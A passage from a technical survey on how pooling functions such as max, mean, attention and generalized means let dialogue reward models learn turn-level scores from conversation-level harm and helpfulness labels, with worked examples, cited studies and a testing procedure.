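| Maximum or average of scores | Learns instance labels | No guarantee, because it can't learn all bag labels |
| Maximum or average of representations | No guarantee | No guarantee |
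| Attention over representations | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Additive | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Conjunctive | Learns instance labels | Learns instance labels |

They argue that additive pooling and attention over representations fail because each instance's prediction uses information about the whole bag. In conjunctive pooling, each prediction depends on its own instance, and the rest of the bag affects only the weights.

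The positive result for conjunctive pooling is weaker than it looks because the proof treats the loss of a weighted average as equal to the weighted average of the separate losses, which isn't true of cross-entropy. For example, if a harmful conversation has two turns of equal weight that score 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69, while the two separate losses average 1.20. The vinegar example also shows that a turn with almost no weight can have any score without much effect on the loss, so an accurate label prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate turn score.

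Their experiments still favour conjunctive pooling. Each bag held ten handwritten digits, and its label depended on combinations, such as containing both a 3 and a 5, or a 1 but no 7. Using instance scores without attention gave a macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, of only 0.33. Attention over representations reached 0.77 and conjunctive pooling 0.75. A second experiment measured how well the models classified whole bags and individual digits.

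| Pooling | Bags, ROC area | Digits, ROC area | Bags, macro-F1 | Digits, macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention over representations | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Additive | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Conjunctive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Attention over representations and conjunctive pooling ranked bags equally well but differed greatly on single digits. These results are averages over repeated runs, without error bars. When Jang and Kwon made the weights more equal, additive pooling's area under the ROC curve for single digits rose from 0.77 to 0.85, which suggests that uneven weights were distorting its scores.

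Wang and colleagues' attention function has the same formula as conjunctive pooling, and in their comparison of five functions it was worse than linear softmax at locating sounds. A possible reason is that their features came from a recurrent network, which passes information from one instance to the next, and there is no guarantee for such features under Jang and Kwon's theory. But linear softmax ran on the same kind of network and made far fewer false alarms, so the recurrent features can't be the whole explanation.

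For models that need context, Jang and Kwon suggest letting it influence the weights but not the scores. They tested this on artificial records of web traffic, where the model had to rank the moments responsible for a label. On a ranking measure with a maximum of 1, a model without information about position scored 0.68. Adding recurrent features to the weights alone raised this to 0.71, while adding them to the predictions alone lowered it to 0.52. The advice is hard to follow in dialogue, where a reply such as "I completely agree" can't be judged without the message before it.

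The evidence from reward models for reasoning is less favourable. Attention did worse than the temperature-weighted softmax in the comparison described earlier, and Jia and colleagues warn that it could learn to put all its weight on the last prefix.

### What attention offers for helpfulness labels

With helpfulness labels, a turn's importance often has little to do with its quality. In the two train-ticket conversations discussed earlier, the booking matters most whether the assistant gets it right or wrong. Suppose the model gives the final booking turn a weight of 0.7 and each of the other three turns 0.1. The conversation with the repaired mistake then gets a quality of 0.81, and the one that ends with the wrong ticket gets 0.33. The model can therefore fit the user's preference while scoring every turn correctly, which it could not do using the average, the worst turn or the best turn.

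*EM-based iterations for multiple instance learning on a query-value model* (2026) studies an extreme version of this separation. One learned vector selects a single instance from the bag, and another determines that instance's value. This selection is the limit of attention as the weights concentrate on one instance. In the train ticket example, the first vector would respond to whether a turn makes a booking, and the second to whether the date is right.

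The weight shift that caused trouble with harmless labels can also help. In the earlier example, raters preferred a conversation with turn qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 to a mediocre one. With equal weights, its pooled quality is 0.725. Training on this preference raises the pooled quality, partly by taking weight away from the 0.2 turn, which is below 0.725. As that turn loses weight, training raises its score less than it would under mean pooling, so the score can stay low.

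In both cases, training preserves a score that disagrees with the label, though that score is wrong for the vinegar turn and right for the slip. The label doesn't show whether the rater forgave a bad turn or the model scored a good turn wrongly, so the outcome depends on what the model has learned from similar text in other conversations.

The best-known use of attention in reward learning comes from simulated robots. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a reward model on people's choices between two short stretches of robot behaviour. Each stretch gets the score

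S = w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ

where rₜ is a reward that depends on everything up to step t, and wₜ is an attention weight computed from the whole stretch. The usual preference loss then compares the two scores. On navigation, walking and object-handling tasks, robots trained with these rewards generally did better than robots trained with rewards from an unweighted sum. That supports weighting as a way to model human preferences, but the rewards also took the history into account, so the weights may not deserve all the credit. Robot behaviour is also a distant analogy for dialogue, where a step is a whole reply and a conversation may have only a handful of them.

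This flexibility requires an assumption that a developer can't easily check. Under max pooling, if a turn scores 0.60 in a harmless conversation, the developer can see that either the score or the label is wrong. Under attention pooling, the same score is acceptable as long as the turn's weight is small. Almost any pattern of turn scores is compatible with the labels for some choice of weights, so a good fit is weak evidence that the scores are correct.

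Learned attention is a poor choice for harm labels because it gives up the standard assumption, which is usually close to the truth. It is more attractive for helpfulness labels, where no fixed rule fits every conversation, provided the developer has some turn labels for testing. A restricted version keeps part of the benefit by letting the weight depend only on the kind of turn, such as a greeting, a clarifying question, a main answer or a correction. The model then learns one raw weight for each kind, and a developer can read that short list and reject it if greetings have more weight than answers.

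## When a turn's score already contains the earlier turns

The pooling functions described so far combine scores that each describe one turn. A reward model built on a language model usually doesn't produce such scores, because it processes the transcript from left to right and its representation of each reply draws on everything before it. Each instance is then a prefix of the conversation rather than a single turn. If a developer builds a dialogue model like the reasoning model of Jia and colleagues, the fifth score in the bathroom conversation describes the whole conversation, not just the goodbye.

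Scoring each turn with the earlier turns as input takes little compute and gives the model the context needed to judge a reply such as "I completely agree", but it also changes the learning problem.

### Why the last prefix is enough

Each prefix of a solution contains all the shorter prefixes, whereas the keys in the locksmith's problem are separate. In Jia and colleagues' setting, an error in one prefix also makes every longer prefix erroneous. The last prefix therefore always has the same label as the whole solution, so a model can predict that label from the last prefix alone.

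If the toxic mixture makes every later prefix harmful too, the correct scores for the bathroom conversation are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. A model that detects harm only at the end would give 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Both sets have a maximum of 1, so both have zero loss under max pooling.

The model's input doesn't show whether more turns follow, so this shortcut works only if the model can detect an ending from the turns so far. Mathematical solutions end with a stated answer, and many chats end with a goodbye. If some conversations stop right after the harmful turn, training on their labels pushes the model to score similar prefixes high wherever they occur.

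Jia and colleagues saw the model come to rely on the shortcut in their preliminary runs, which used max pooling on Math-Shepherd, the training set of their main experiments. The predicted error probability, averaged by relative position over 1,024 faulty solutions, stayed near zero until the final step, where it rose sharply. On separate problems with human step labels, the model's F1 for finding the first error improved early in training and then collapsed.

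The gradient of max pooling can explain why the earlier scores fell to zero. Training on a faulty solution raises only the highest score, which soon belongs to the last prefix. Training on a correct solution lowers the highest score, which may belong to any prefix. Training therefore lowers the scores of earlier prefixes but hardly ever raises them. The collapse doesn't show in the loss, because the collapsed scores fit the labels as well as the correct ones do. Plotting the average score by position reveals the problem without requiring turn labels.

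The collapse may be milder for harm labels in dialogue than for labels in mathematics, which depend on a final answer that first appears in the last step. In the bathroom conversation, all the evidence is there by the third turn, so a model that scores the harm only at the goodbye has to use a sentence from two turns earlier. Ratings of whether the user got what they wanted are more like the mathematical labels, since the outcome often becomes clear only at the end.

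### Attention and late evidence

Jia and colleagues warn that learned attention can fail in the same way. If the raw weight rises by 3 from each prefix to the next, the last prefix gets at least 95% of the total weight in a conversation of any length, so the pooled prediction almost equals the last score. The earlier scores would then get almost no training and could have any value, whereas max pooling pushed them to zero.

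*When Evidence is Sparse* (Baidya, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies attention to prefixes of real dialogues to raise an alert before a conversation fails. The model applies conjunctive pooling to the prefixes' risk scores, also takes each prefix's relative position as input, and learns only from whether the conversation failed.

They compared the resulting evidence signal with a simpler predictor, trained with the conversation's final label on every prefix. Both raise an alert as soon as their score crosses a threshold. The table shows the best accuracy over all thresholds. It also shows the relative position, in failed conversations, of the first turn that three language-model judges rated highly relevant to the failure after reading the full transcript.

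| Data set | First relevant turn (% of length) | Accuracy, label copied to prefixes (%) | Accuracy, attention evidence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer support | 72.9 | 69.5 | 89.0 |
| Appointment booking | 83.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 |
| Persuading people to donate | 59.0 | 64.7 | 74.5 |
| Agents using apps | 62.8 | 74.8 | 79.3 |
| Agents in a text-based household | 68.6 | 92.5 | 96.4 |

The attention signal was more accurate everywhere but rose much later. This could mean that the model learned to rely on the last prefix, or that the evidence comes late. The judges' ratings support the second explanation, and human annotators found a similar pattern in 50 conversations. However, the judges knew how each conversation ended, which may have led them to focus on the final turns. Baidya and colleagues also caution that the turns with the largest learned contributions aren't necessarily the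 ones that mattered most.

The simpler predictor is less accurate partly because of the alert rule. Alerting at the first score above a threshold is the same as applying the threshold to the maximum score over all prefixes, so one brief false alarm early in a conversation is enough to make the final verdict wrong.

### A harmful turn, or harm so far

A prefix score can represent several things, and the table gives the correct values for the bathroom conversation under three possible targets. The values for the third target assume that 5.7% of conversations are harmful, as in the safety tests described earlier, and that the first two turns don't help predict what follows.

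| Target | Greeting | Tiles | Mixture | Scrubbing | Goodbye |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This turn is harmful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm has occurred by now | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The conversation will be labeled harmful | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows have the same maximum, so a harmful label doesn't determine which of them the model learns. The third row is a forecast, which a model learns when every prefix gets the final label. Copying the label mislabels turns, but it is a valid way to train a forecast. A forecast can rise when the user asks for something dangerous, before the assistant has replied.

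If training uses the second row as the penalty for each turn, it penalizes the scrubbing advice and the goodbye as well as the mixture. After one breach, every further reply adds the same penalty whether it is good or bad, so the assistant can reduce the total only by ending the conversation.

The second target never decreases, and a developer can build this constraint into the model. *ParetoMIL*, a 2025 workshop paper, does so for early alerts in dialogue, again using only labels for whole conversations. Its scorer reads each turn in the context of the earlier ones, and a monotone pooling function combines the scores into a risk that never falls. A separate policy, trained by reinforcement learning, determines when to alert, and a setting adjusts the balance between speed and accuracy without retraining.

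A running maximum has this monotone property, and so does a running noisy-OR, in which the risk Rₜ after turn t is

Rₜ = 1 − (1 − Rₜ₋₁)(1 − pₜ)

The paper reports a better balance of speed and accuracy than strong baselines. That balance is useful for alerts, but the result doesn't establish that the risk rises at the right turn. Monotone pooling also doesn't prevent the collapse, because the scores 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 never decrease.

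A helpfulness score for the conversation so far must be able to fall and recover. Suppose it measures how well off the user is after each turn. In the train booking where the assistant corrects its mistake, the values might be 0.4 after it finds a connection, 0.3 after it quotes the wrong fare, 0.6 after the correction and 0.9 after the booking. In the conversation that ends with the wrong ticket, they might be 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1.

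Here the last value should predict the rating, and the maximum would be wrong for the second conversation. But if only the last value enters the loss, the model learns to score earlier prefixes only from conversations that ended at a similar point. Those conversations are a biased sample, because users who leave after two turns are often already satisfied or fed up.

### Removing what the assistant has taken back

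Jia and colleagues' untested proposal for corrections, described earlier, is to score only the argument that remains after a retraction. They represent the argument as a graph in which each node is a premise or a conclusion, and arrows connect each conclusion to the statements it relies on. The graph contains an error if any node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes it relies on. Adding nodes can never remove an error, but a retraction can, because it deletes nodes. After each step, the reward model would score the remaining graph, written out as an ordinary argument.

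In dialogue, the counterpart would be a record of what the user can currently rely on, such as facts, open requests and completed actions. After the assistant corrects the fare, the record would contain only the right fare. The reward model would score this record instead of the transcript, so it would need training on such records.

Some things must stay in the record even if the assistant later tries to undo them. These include the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, the time the user lost and, for a harm label, the breach itself. Another language model would probably write the record, and it might delete a claim that the user still believes because the assistant corrected it only vaguely. The reward model would then score a situation that is better than the user's real one.

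### Learning rewards that depend on a hidden history

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, studied this problem before language models dominated reward modeling. They point out that reward models usually treat a person's judgement as a sum of independent judgements of single steps. In reality, what someone has already seen can affect how they judge the next step, for example through their mood. Their model therefore gives each step t a reward that also depends on a hidden state h:

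total = R(step 1, h₁) + … + R(step n, hₙ)

Each hidden state is computed from the previous one and the current step. The learner sees only the steps and the total.

They compared four designs. Three use an LSTM, a network that carries a short list of numbers from step to step as its memory.

- The first has no memory. It scores each step separately and adds up the scores.
- The second reads the whole sequence and predicts the total from its final memory. Afterwards, it also makes a prediction from the memory at each earlier step, and the difference between successive predictions serves as the step's reward.
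- The third predicts a reward from the memory at every step and learns by adding these rewards up.
- The fourth works like the third but also sees the current step directly, so its memory needs to hold only the relevant history.

Four of the five tasks involve moving to a treasure on a flat map, and the model receives only the current position. In one, the treasure subtracts a point per time step for the first 50 steps and adds one per step after that. In another, the treasure keeps moving. In a third, it is worthless without a key, and in the fourth, its value depends on time spent at a charging point. The fifth task is a simulated moon lander that must stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off again and hover.

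The fourth design was the best on average at predicting both totals and single rewards. The results for the key task show how far these two abilities can diverge:

| Design | Error on totals | Error on single rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Differences between predicted totals | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Learned rewards from memory | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Learned rewards from memory and current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

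The second design predicted totals best, but its rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the model without memory, with wide variation between runs. Early and colleagues think the inaccuracy probably arose because individual rewards played no part in its training. In the lander task, agents trained on the fourth design's rewards learned to hover, while those trained on the other two LSTM designs' rewards almost never did.

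This result is encouraging for reward models that read the context, but the conditions were favorable. A formula generated the labels, and the total really was a sum. The third and fourth designs could also have fitted the totals by assigning the whole amount to the last step, much like the collapsed reasoning model. Their memory held only two numbers, which probably made it hard to store a running total as well as the history. A language model's representation is far larger, so it doesn't have this limit.

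### From prefix scores to turn rewards

A developer can turn prefix scores into rewards only if the earlier scores are meaningful. The smoothed maximum helps because it gives every prefix some credit. At a temperature of 1, the correct scores of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 have a loss of 0.22, while the collapsed scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 have a loss of 0.90. At a temperature of 0.2, the losses are 0.004 and 0.027, so training discourages collapse much less. However, a higher temperature also pushes up the scores of harmless turns, as described earlier.

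Jia and colleagues give an example of their model working well. The problem asks for different whole numbers whose product is 84, and the solution's third step wrongly uses 2 twice. The model gave the four prefixes error probabilities of 0.18, 0.03, 0.84 and 0.94. The fourth score is high only because that prefix still contains the third step's error, so these scores can't serve directly as penalties for single steps.

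Subtracting each prefix score from the next removes the earlier turns' contribution. The second, third and fourth steps then change the estimated error by −0.15, 0.81 and 0.10, so most of the error is attributed to the third. In the train example, if the user starts at 0, the conversation with the repaired mistake gives turn rewards of 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The assistant gets −0.1 for the wrong fare and 0.3 for correcting it.

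The differences between successive scores add up to the last score minus the first, whatever happens in between, so neither filler nor making a mistake in order to repair it raises the total. But if the scores have collapsed, subtraction assigns all the blame to the goodbye. It also misses repeated harm, because once the toxic mixture has raised the score to 1, the advice to keep the window shut can't raise it further. A developer could delete the first harmful turn and score the rest again, although later replies that refer to it might then make little sense.

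Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use differences to train search agents, which are language models that answer difficult questions by calling search tools many times. After each tool call, a fixed copy of the starting model reads the transcript and estimates how likely the known correct answer is. The reward depends on the gap d that remains, which is the answer's average negative log-probability per word fragment plus a small constant:

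reward = log( d before the call / d after the call )

Halving the gap always gives a reward of 0.69, while a drop from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02. A language model can estimate the next words after any text, so this method doesn't rely on a classifier trained only on complete sequences, as the second design of Early and colleagues does. Training raised a small model's score on a search benchmark from 7.2 to 35.6, but the turn rewards don't account for all of that gain, because training also used the ordinary reward for correct answers.

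Tao and colleagues note that the change after a single call misses delayed effects. A search may return only a list of links, and the answer becomes likely only when the agent opens one. They therefore reward each call with a weighted average of the next few changes, so the rewards no longer add up exactly to the overall change. The question about the tiles in the bathroom conversation has the same problem, because its benefit appears only in later advice. The larger obstacle in dialogue is that most conversations have no known correct answer to measure progress against.

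*EIBench* (2026) avoids that obstacle with a simulated user. The simulator updates the user's emotions and attitude towards the assistant after every reply, and a turn earns a reward if it leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. Developers can't observe these states directly in real users, so they would need another model to estimate them, and the rewards would include that model's errors.

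Another approach is to shrink each instance by limiting the context window, so the model scores each reply with only a few earlier turns. If the window holds only the current and previous turns, the goodbye's instance no longer contains the toxic mixture, so the last instance can't predict the label by itself. The scrubbing advice still shares a window with the mixture, so the model may blame the advice, one turn too late. The model also can't detect harm that depends on something said ten turns earlier. The developer has to run the model separately on each window. Limiting how far back each layer looks isn't enough, because information from earlier turns can still reach the current one through successive layers.

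Encoding each reply entirely on its own restores the classical assumption that a score depends only on its own turn, so max pooling can no longer collapse onto the last prefix. But the model loses all context, and on the key task the memoryless design's error on totals is about 20 times that of the best design with memory. A modest compromise is to include the user message that each reply answers. The model can then tell agreement with a slur from agreement about the weather, but it can't recognize that a reply completes instructions begun several turns earlier.

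## Choosing a pooling function and testing its assumption

Before choosing a pooling function, a developer needs to know which rule the annotators followed and whether one label records more than one kind of judgement. The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the rule that takes annotators from the turns to the conversation label.
2. Split any label that mixes harm with helpfulness, and give each part its own output and pooling function.
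3. For each label, choose the simplest pooling function that matches the rule.
4. Test the rule on a small sample with ratings of both turns and conversations, then test the trained model on conversations with known changes.
5. Use the turn scores as rewards only if they pass.

### The annotators' rule

Annotation guidelines often don't settle the important cases, so it helps to show annotators several versions of one conversation. For the bathroom conversation, the developer could add a retraction of the toxic mixture, add five good replies, or move the mixture to the first turn. If annotators flag every version, the standard assumption fits. If the retraction changes their verdict, the rule depends on order, and neither the maximum nor the average can represent it.

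The developer should also ask whether reviewers judged the user's messages and whether they marked conversations down for length. If they did, the scores of the assistant's turns may partly reflect the user's messages and the conversation's length.

### Separate outputs for harm and helpfulness

Suppose the instructions ask for a rating of overall helpfulness but require the lowest rating if any reply is unsafe. An average may fit the first part, and the maximum harm probability fits the second. Each turn then needs separate scores for helpfulness and harm, because a needless refusal is unhelpful but harmless, and a reply that recommends a toxic cleaning mixture is harmful even though the mixture may clean the tiles well.

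The model should therefore give each turn a harm probability pₜ and a separate quality score qₜ, which no longer equals 1 − pₜ. If the project has one label for each, training adds two losses:

L = L_harm( harm label, max(p₁, …, pₙ) ) + λ × L_help( rating, (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n )

where λ sets how much the helpfulness loss counts. If the project has only the mixed rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the model can predict

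rating = (1 − P) × Q

where P is the pooled harm probability and Q the pooled quality. Say the five turns of the bathroom conversation have an average quality of 0.82, and the model recognizes the mixture, so P = 0.99. The predicted rating is 0.01, close to the rater's 0. The derivative with respect to Q is 1 − P, also 0.01, so the low rating barely affects the quality scores of the greeting and the goodbye.

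This works less well early in training. If P is only 0.10, the derivative is 0.90 for Q and −0.82 for P, so the same rating lowers every quality score and raises the mixture's harm probability. The mixed rating doesn't show whether the rater objected to danger or uselessness. Reviewers could supply that information by labeling harm separately in a sample of low-rated conversations.

### The simplest function that matches

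The simplest pooling function has the fewest learned parameters. The maximum and the average have none, a softmax has a temperature, and attention has an extra network. Each added parameter gives the model another way to fit the conversation labels with the wrong turn scores.

Developers can't make some of these choices, such as the softmax temperature, from conversation labels alone. Jia and colleagues tried 20 temperatures, from 0.1 to 2.0, on one of four sets of problems with human step labels, then used the best one on the other three without further tuning. A developer can do the same with two sets of turn-labeled conversations, one for choosing the temperature and one for the final test.

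### Fitting a generalized mean

A small sample with ratings of both turns and conversations can test the rule before anyone trains a reward model. The generalized mean is useful here because one number, the exponent k, moves it from the minimum through the average to the maximum:

M = [ (q₁ᵏ + … + qₙᵏ)/n ]^(1/k)

The formula gives the average at k = 1. It approaches the minimum as k falls towards −∞ and the maximum as k rises towards +∞. It is undefined at k = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean.

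*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses this family to infer from past decisions how a policy maker weighs different people's interests. A policy that gives two people utilities of 3 and 0 has a higher total but a lower minimum than one that gives them 1 each, so the choice between them is evidence about the exponent. In dialogue, turn ratings take the place of people's utilities.

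The table applies the formula to three invented four-turn conversations. The last column gives the root-mean-square difference between M and the overall ratings in the bottom row.

| Exponent k | One slip (0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.9) | One good reply (0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2) | Uneven (0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 0.4) | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| −5 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
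| −1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 1 (average) | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| +∞ (maximum) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Raters' overall rating | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.55 | |

The best exponent is about −1. These raters give bad turns more weight than good ones, but the worst turn doesn't decide the rating alone. Mean pooling would predict 0.73 for the conversation with one slip, so training would push the scores of its good replies below their true quality to reach 0.50. A smoothed minimum at a moderate temperature would be a better choice. An exponent near 1 would have supported mean pooling, and one well below −5 would have supported the minimum.

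Real ratings are noisier, so the developer should repeat the fit on random resamples of the conversations. If the best exponent ranges from −3 to 2 across resamples, the sample is too small to choose between a smoothed minimum and the average. Conversations whose turns are all equally good don't help narrow this range, because M is the same for every exponent.

Preferences can also narrow the range for the exponent. If raters prefer the conversation with one slip to one where every turn has quality 0.5, the exponent must be above about −0.85.

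Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if every individual has equal weight, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of individuals. If random mistakes affect a quarter of the comparisons, the bound is four times as high. Learning a separate weight for each individual, or for each position in a conversation, multiplies the bound by roughly the number of individuals. These are worst-case bounds with large constants. For five turns, their theorem guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible, with 95% confidence, only after about 2.6 million comparisons. A few hundred will often be enough in practice, but the resampling has to confirm this.

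An exponent can fit the mean ratings well even when no rater followed the rule it represents. If half the raters judged a conversation by its worst turn and half by the average of its turns, the mean ratings would be 0.46, 0.29 and 0.50, and an exponent of −1 would match all three to within 0.04. Fitting each rater or each type of task separately can reveal such a mixture. A turn rating of zero can also distort the fit, because it makes M zero at any negative exponent. The developer should therefore set the lowest rating to a small positive number and check that the result doesn't depend on which number.

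The generalized mean also ignores order. The two train-ticket conversations, one with a repaired mistake and one that ends with the wrong ticket, get the same M at every exponent. So after the fit, the developer should compare the remaining errors with the quality of the last turn. If M is usually too low when the conversation ends well, the pooling function needs a term for the ending. It is also better to have different people rate the turns and the conversations, because raters' memory of their own turn ratings was a problem in the human studies described earlier.

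A simpler test for yes-or-no harm labels is to measure how often reviewers flag conversations with zero, one, two or more harmful turns. Flag rates of 4%, 93% and 96% for zero, one and two harmful turns would support the standard assumption that one harmful turn is enough. Rates of 4%, 12% and 35%, rising to 88% at four, would suggest a threshold of several harmful turns.

### Padding a conversation

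A padding test adds harmless turns to a conversation and checks whether the pooled prediction changes as the label would. For example, the bathroom conversation has turn scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, and the test adds fifteen turns that score 0.05 each.

| Pooling function | 5 turns | 20 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Linear softmax | 0.43 | 0.26 |
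| Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.71 | 0.86 |

A reviewer who flags the short conversation for its toxic mixture will also flag the long one. For that label, the maximum correctly stays at 0.60, while the mean and linear softmax incorrectly fall. Noisy-OR should rise only if each new turn adds a real, independent risk, which is not the case if the new turns come from chats that reviewers have already cleared.

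When a label records the share of harmful replies, the mean should fall, because that share has dropped from one in five to one in twenty. Linear softmax also falls, but only to 0.26, far above the true share of 0.05, so its change suits neither label.

For helpfulness labels, suppose each turn's quality is one minus its score in the example. Adding the fifteen replies then raises the mean quality from 0.82 to 0.92, which is reasonable if they answer further questions but not if they are pleasantries that waste the user's time.

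The calculation assumes that the padding leaves the five original scores unchanged. To test that, the developer has to add real text, before the harmful turn in some copies and after it in others, and run the model again. If each score measures the harm so far in the conversation, every turn after the harmful one should score high, so padding placed there would raise the mean instead of lowering it.

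### Conversations built from known turns

If reviewers have judged a few thousand turns one by one, a developer can assemble conversations from those turns, label each conversation by the intended pooling rule, and train a model on only the conversation labels. The developer can then use the reviewers' judgments to check how many harmful turns the model identifies. If it identifies them in the assembled conversations but not in real ones, the training method works, and the problem is more likely to be the rule, errors in the real labels, or context that the assembled conversations lack.

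In *FRACTAL*, Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) made faulty summaries in a similar way. In some summaries they replaced sentences with a language model's guess at the next sentence. In others they masked names, numbers and verbs and had another model fill the gaps. They counted every changed sentence as unsupported by the source documents. Some guesses may have been true by chance, and a model could learn to recognize the generator's style instead of the errors. For dialogue, it would be safer to take the harmful and harmless turns from the same assistant.

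Several variations address biases described earlier:

- Put two harmful turns in one conversation, to see whether the model finds the second.
- Move the harmful turn from the start to the end, to see whether its score changes.
- Add an apology after every harmful turn and nowhere else, to see how much blame the apology gets.
- Put the materials in one turn and the procedure in another, to see whether the model flags only the combination.

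Raff and Holt's published tests, described earlier, add a misleading signal that a model should ignore.

A developer can also test a trained model by replacing one turn. If diluted vinegar replaces the toxic mixture, the third turn's score should fall and the first two should stay the same. With attention pooling, the developer should check the third score as well as the pooled prediction, since the prediction can change just because the turn received less attention weight.

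Simulated users are another source of turns with known effects. *EIBench* tracks the user's state after each reply and converts the final state into an outcome between −1 and 1. A developer could train on the outcomes alone and compare the learned turn scores with the changes in state after each reply. However, the final state accumulates these changes, so sum pooling should do well almost by design, and its success would be little evidence about harm labels.

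### Error rates by conversation length

Overall accuracy can hide errors that depend on conversation length, because long conversations contain harm more often than short ones. The developer should group the test conversations by number of turns and, for each group, calculate the share of harmless conversations the model flags and the share of harmful ones it misses.

With mean pooling, the model should miss more cases as conversations get longer. Noisy-OR should instead produce more false alarms, unless training has lowered the turn scores to compensate.

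Max pooling is also affected by conversation length, but the padding test didn't show this because every added turn scored 0.05. Real models sometimes give a harmless turn a high score. If this happens independently for 1% of harmless turns, max pooling will wrongly flag 5% of harmless conversations with five turns, 18% of those with twenty and 33% of those with forty. The remedy is a more accurate turn scorer or a higher threshold for long conversations, not a switch to the mean.

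Estimates from small groups are rough. With 100 harmless conversations in a group and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

### Tests of pooling on text

Few studies have tested pooling on text by checking the scores of its parts. Makhija and colleagues did so on six data sets, where the parts were sentences or solution steps. They chose one pooling rule for each data set. They used the maximum for whether a passage answers a question, because one sentence that answers it is enough, and the minimum for whether a summary or solution is sound, because every part must be sound. For preferences between two answers, they averaged the sentence scores.

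The table gives the area under the ROC curve for single sentences or steps, where 0.5 is chance. The "whole-text model" was trained on complete texts and then scored sentences separately. "Pooling with extras" is the full method, which adds hints such as a sentence's similarity to the question. Except with preferences, it then turns the predictions into sentence labels that agree with the text's label and trains again. For example, if no sentence in a harmful text scores as harmful, this step labels the highest-scoring one harmful.

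| Data set | Rule | Whole-text model | Pooling alone | Pooling with extras | Trained on sentence labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages that may hold an answer | Maximum | 0.582 | 0.662 | 0.687 | 0.734 |
| Summaries, AquaMuSe | Minimum | 0.695 | 0.747 | 0.815 | 0.878 |
| Summaries, WikiCatSum | Minimum | – | 0.478 | 0.643 | 0.831 |
| Mathematics solutions | Minimum | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.593 | 0.652 |
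| Preferences between answers | Average | 0.491 | 0.511 | 0.537 | 0.652 |

In the sixth data set, sentences have relevance grades from 0 to 4, and the rule was the maximum. The average error was 0.319 for the whole-text model, 0.304 with pooling and 0.293 with the extras. Training on sentence labels gave 0.283.

The pooling model scored sentences better than the whole-text model in every comparison. On the answer passages, the two models judged whole passages almost equally well (0.678 and 0.681), so comparing them only on passage labels would have missed the difference in sentence scoring.

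The preference result is discouraging for helpfulness. Human choices between two answers are the closest of the six to a preference between conversations, and on these pooling alone was barely better than chance. The full method reached 0.537, while plain text similarity, with no training on preferences, reached 0.535. One reason may be that the sentence labels covered only irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, while people presumably also cared about other things, such as accuracy. If so, the raters did not choose answers by averaging relevance scores.

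The extras also account for much of the full method's performance on other data sets. On WikiCatSum, a ready-made model that checks whether one text supports another scored 0.639, almost the same as the full method. Makhija and colleagues also added sentence labels for 20% of the training data. Using those labels alone scored 0.773 on WikiCatSum, but combining them with the full method lowered the score to 0.662. On the other three data sets in that test, the combination scored slightly higher than the sentence labels alone. A developer who has some turn labels should therefore also train a model on them alone, to check whether pooling helps.

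The study can't show how much a wrong rule hurts performance, because no experiment used two different rules on the same data. On WikiCatSum, the study compared three formulas for the minimum. Without hints, the exact minimum scored 0.478, a generalized mean 0.463 and the product 0.449. The exact minimum's score varied by 0.065 between runs, so the order may be due to chance.

Makhija and colleagues then used their scores as rewards. In mathematics, final answers were right 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.9% when only the whole solution earned a reward. In question answering, the overlap with reference answers rose slightly, from 42.8 to 43.2. But Claude 3 Opus, acting as judge, found the answers of the model trained on whole-answer preferences more relevant for 62.7% of questions. This result appears in their table, but their discussion mentions only the gain in overlap.

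An older study did compare several rules on the same data. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* learned a reward between 0 and 1 for each token from rankings of whole texts, and then trained a language model with those rewards. It pooled them with the average, the sum, or the soft maximum

S = β log( exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(rₙ/β) )

where rₜ is the reward of token t and β = 2. The soft minimum uses −β in place of β. The table shows the overlap of the resulting summaries with reference summaries, and the accuracy of a text classifier when the trained model wrote its prompts.

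| Pooling function | Summaries, CNN/DailyMail | Summaries, XSum | Prompts, sentiment | Prompts, news topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 40.94 | 33.62 | 92.6 | 82.8 |
| Sum | 40.70 | 33.27 | 92.6 | 82.8 |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 | 33.57 | 91.9 | 82.4 |
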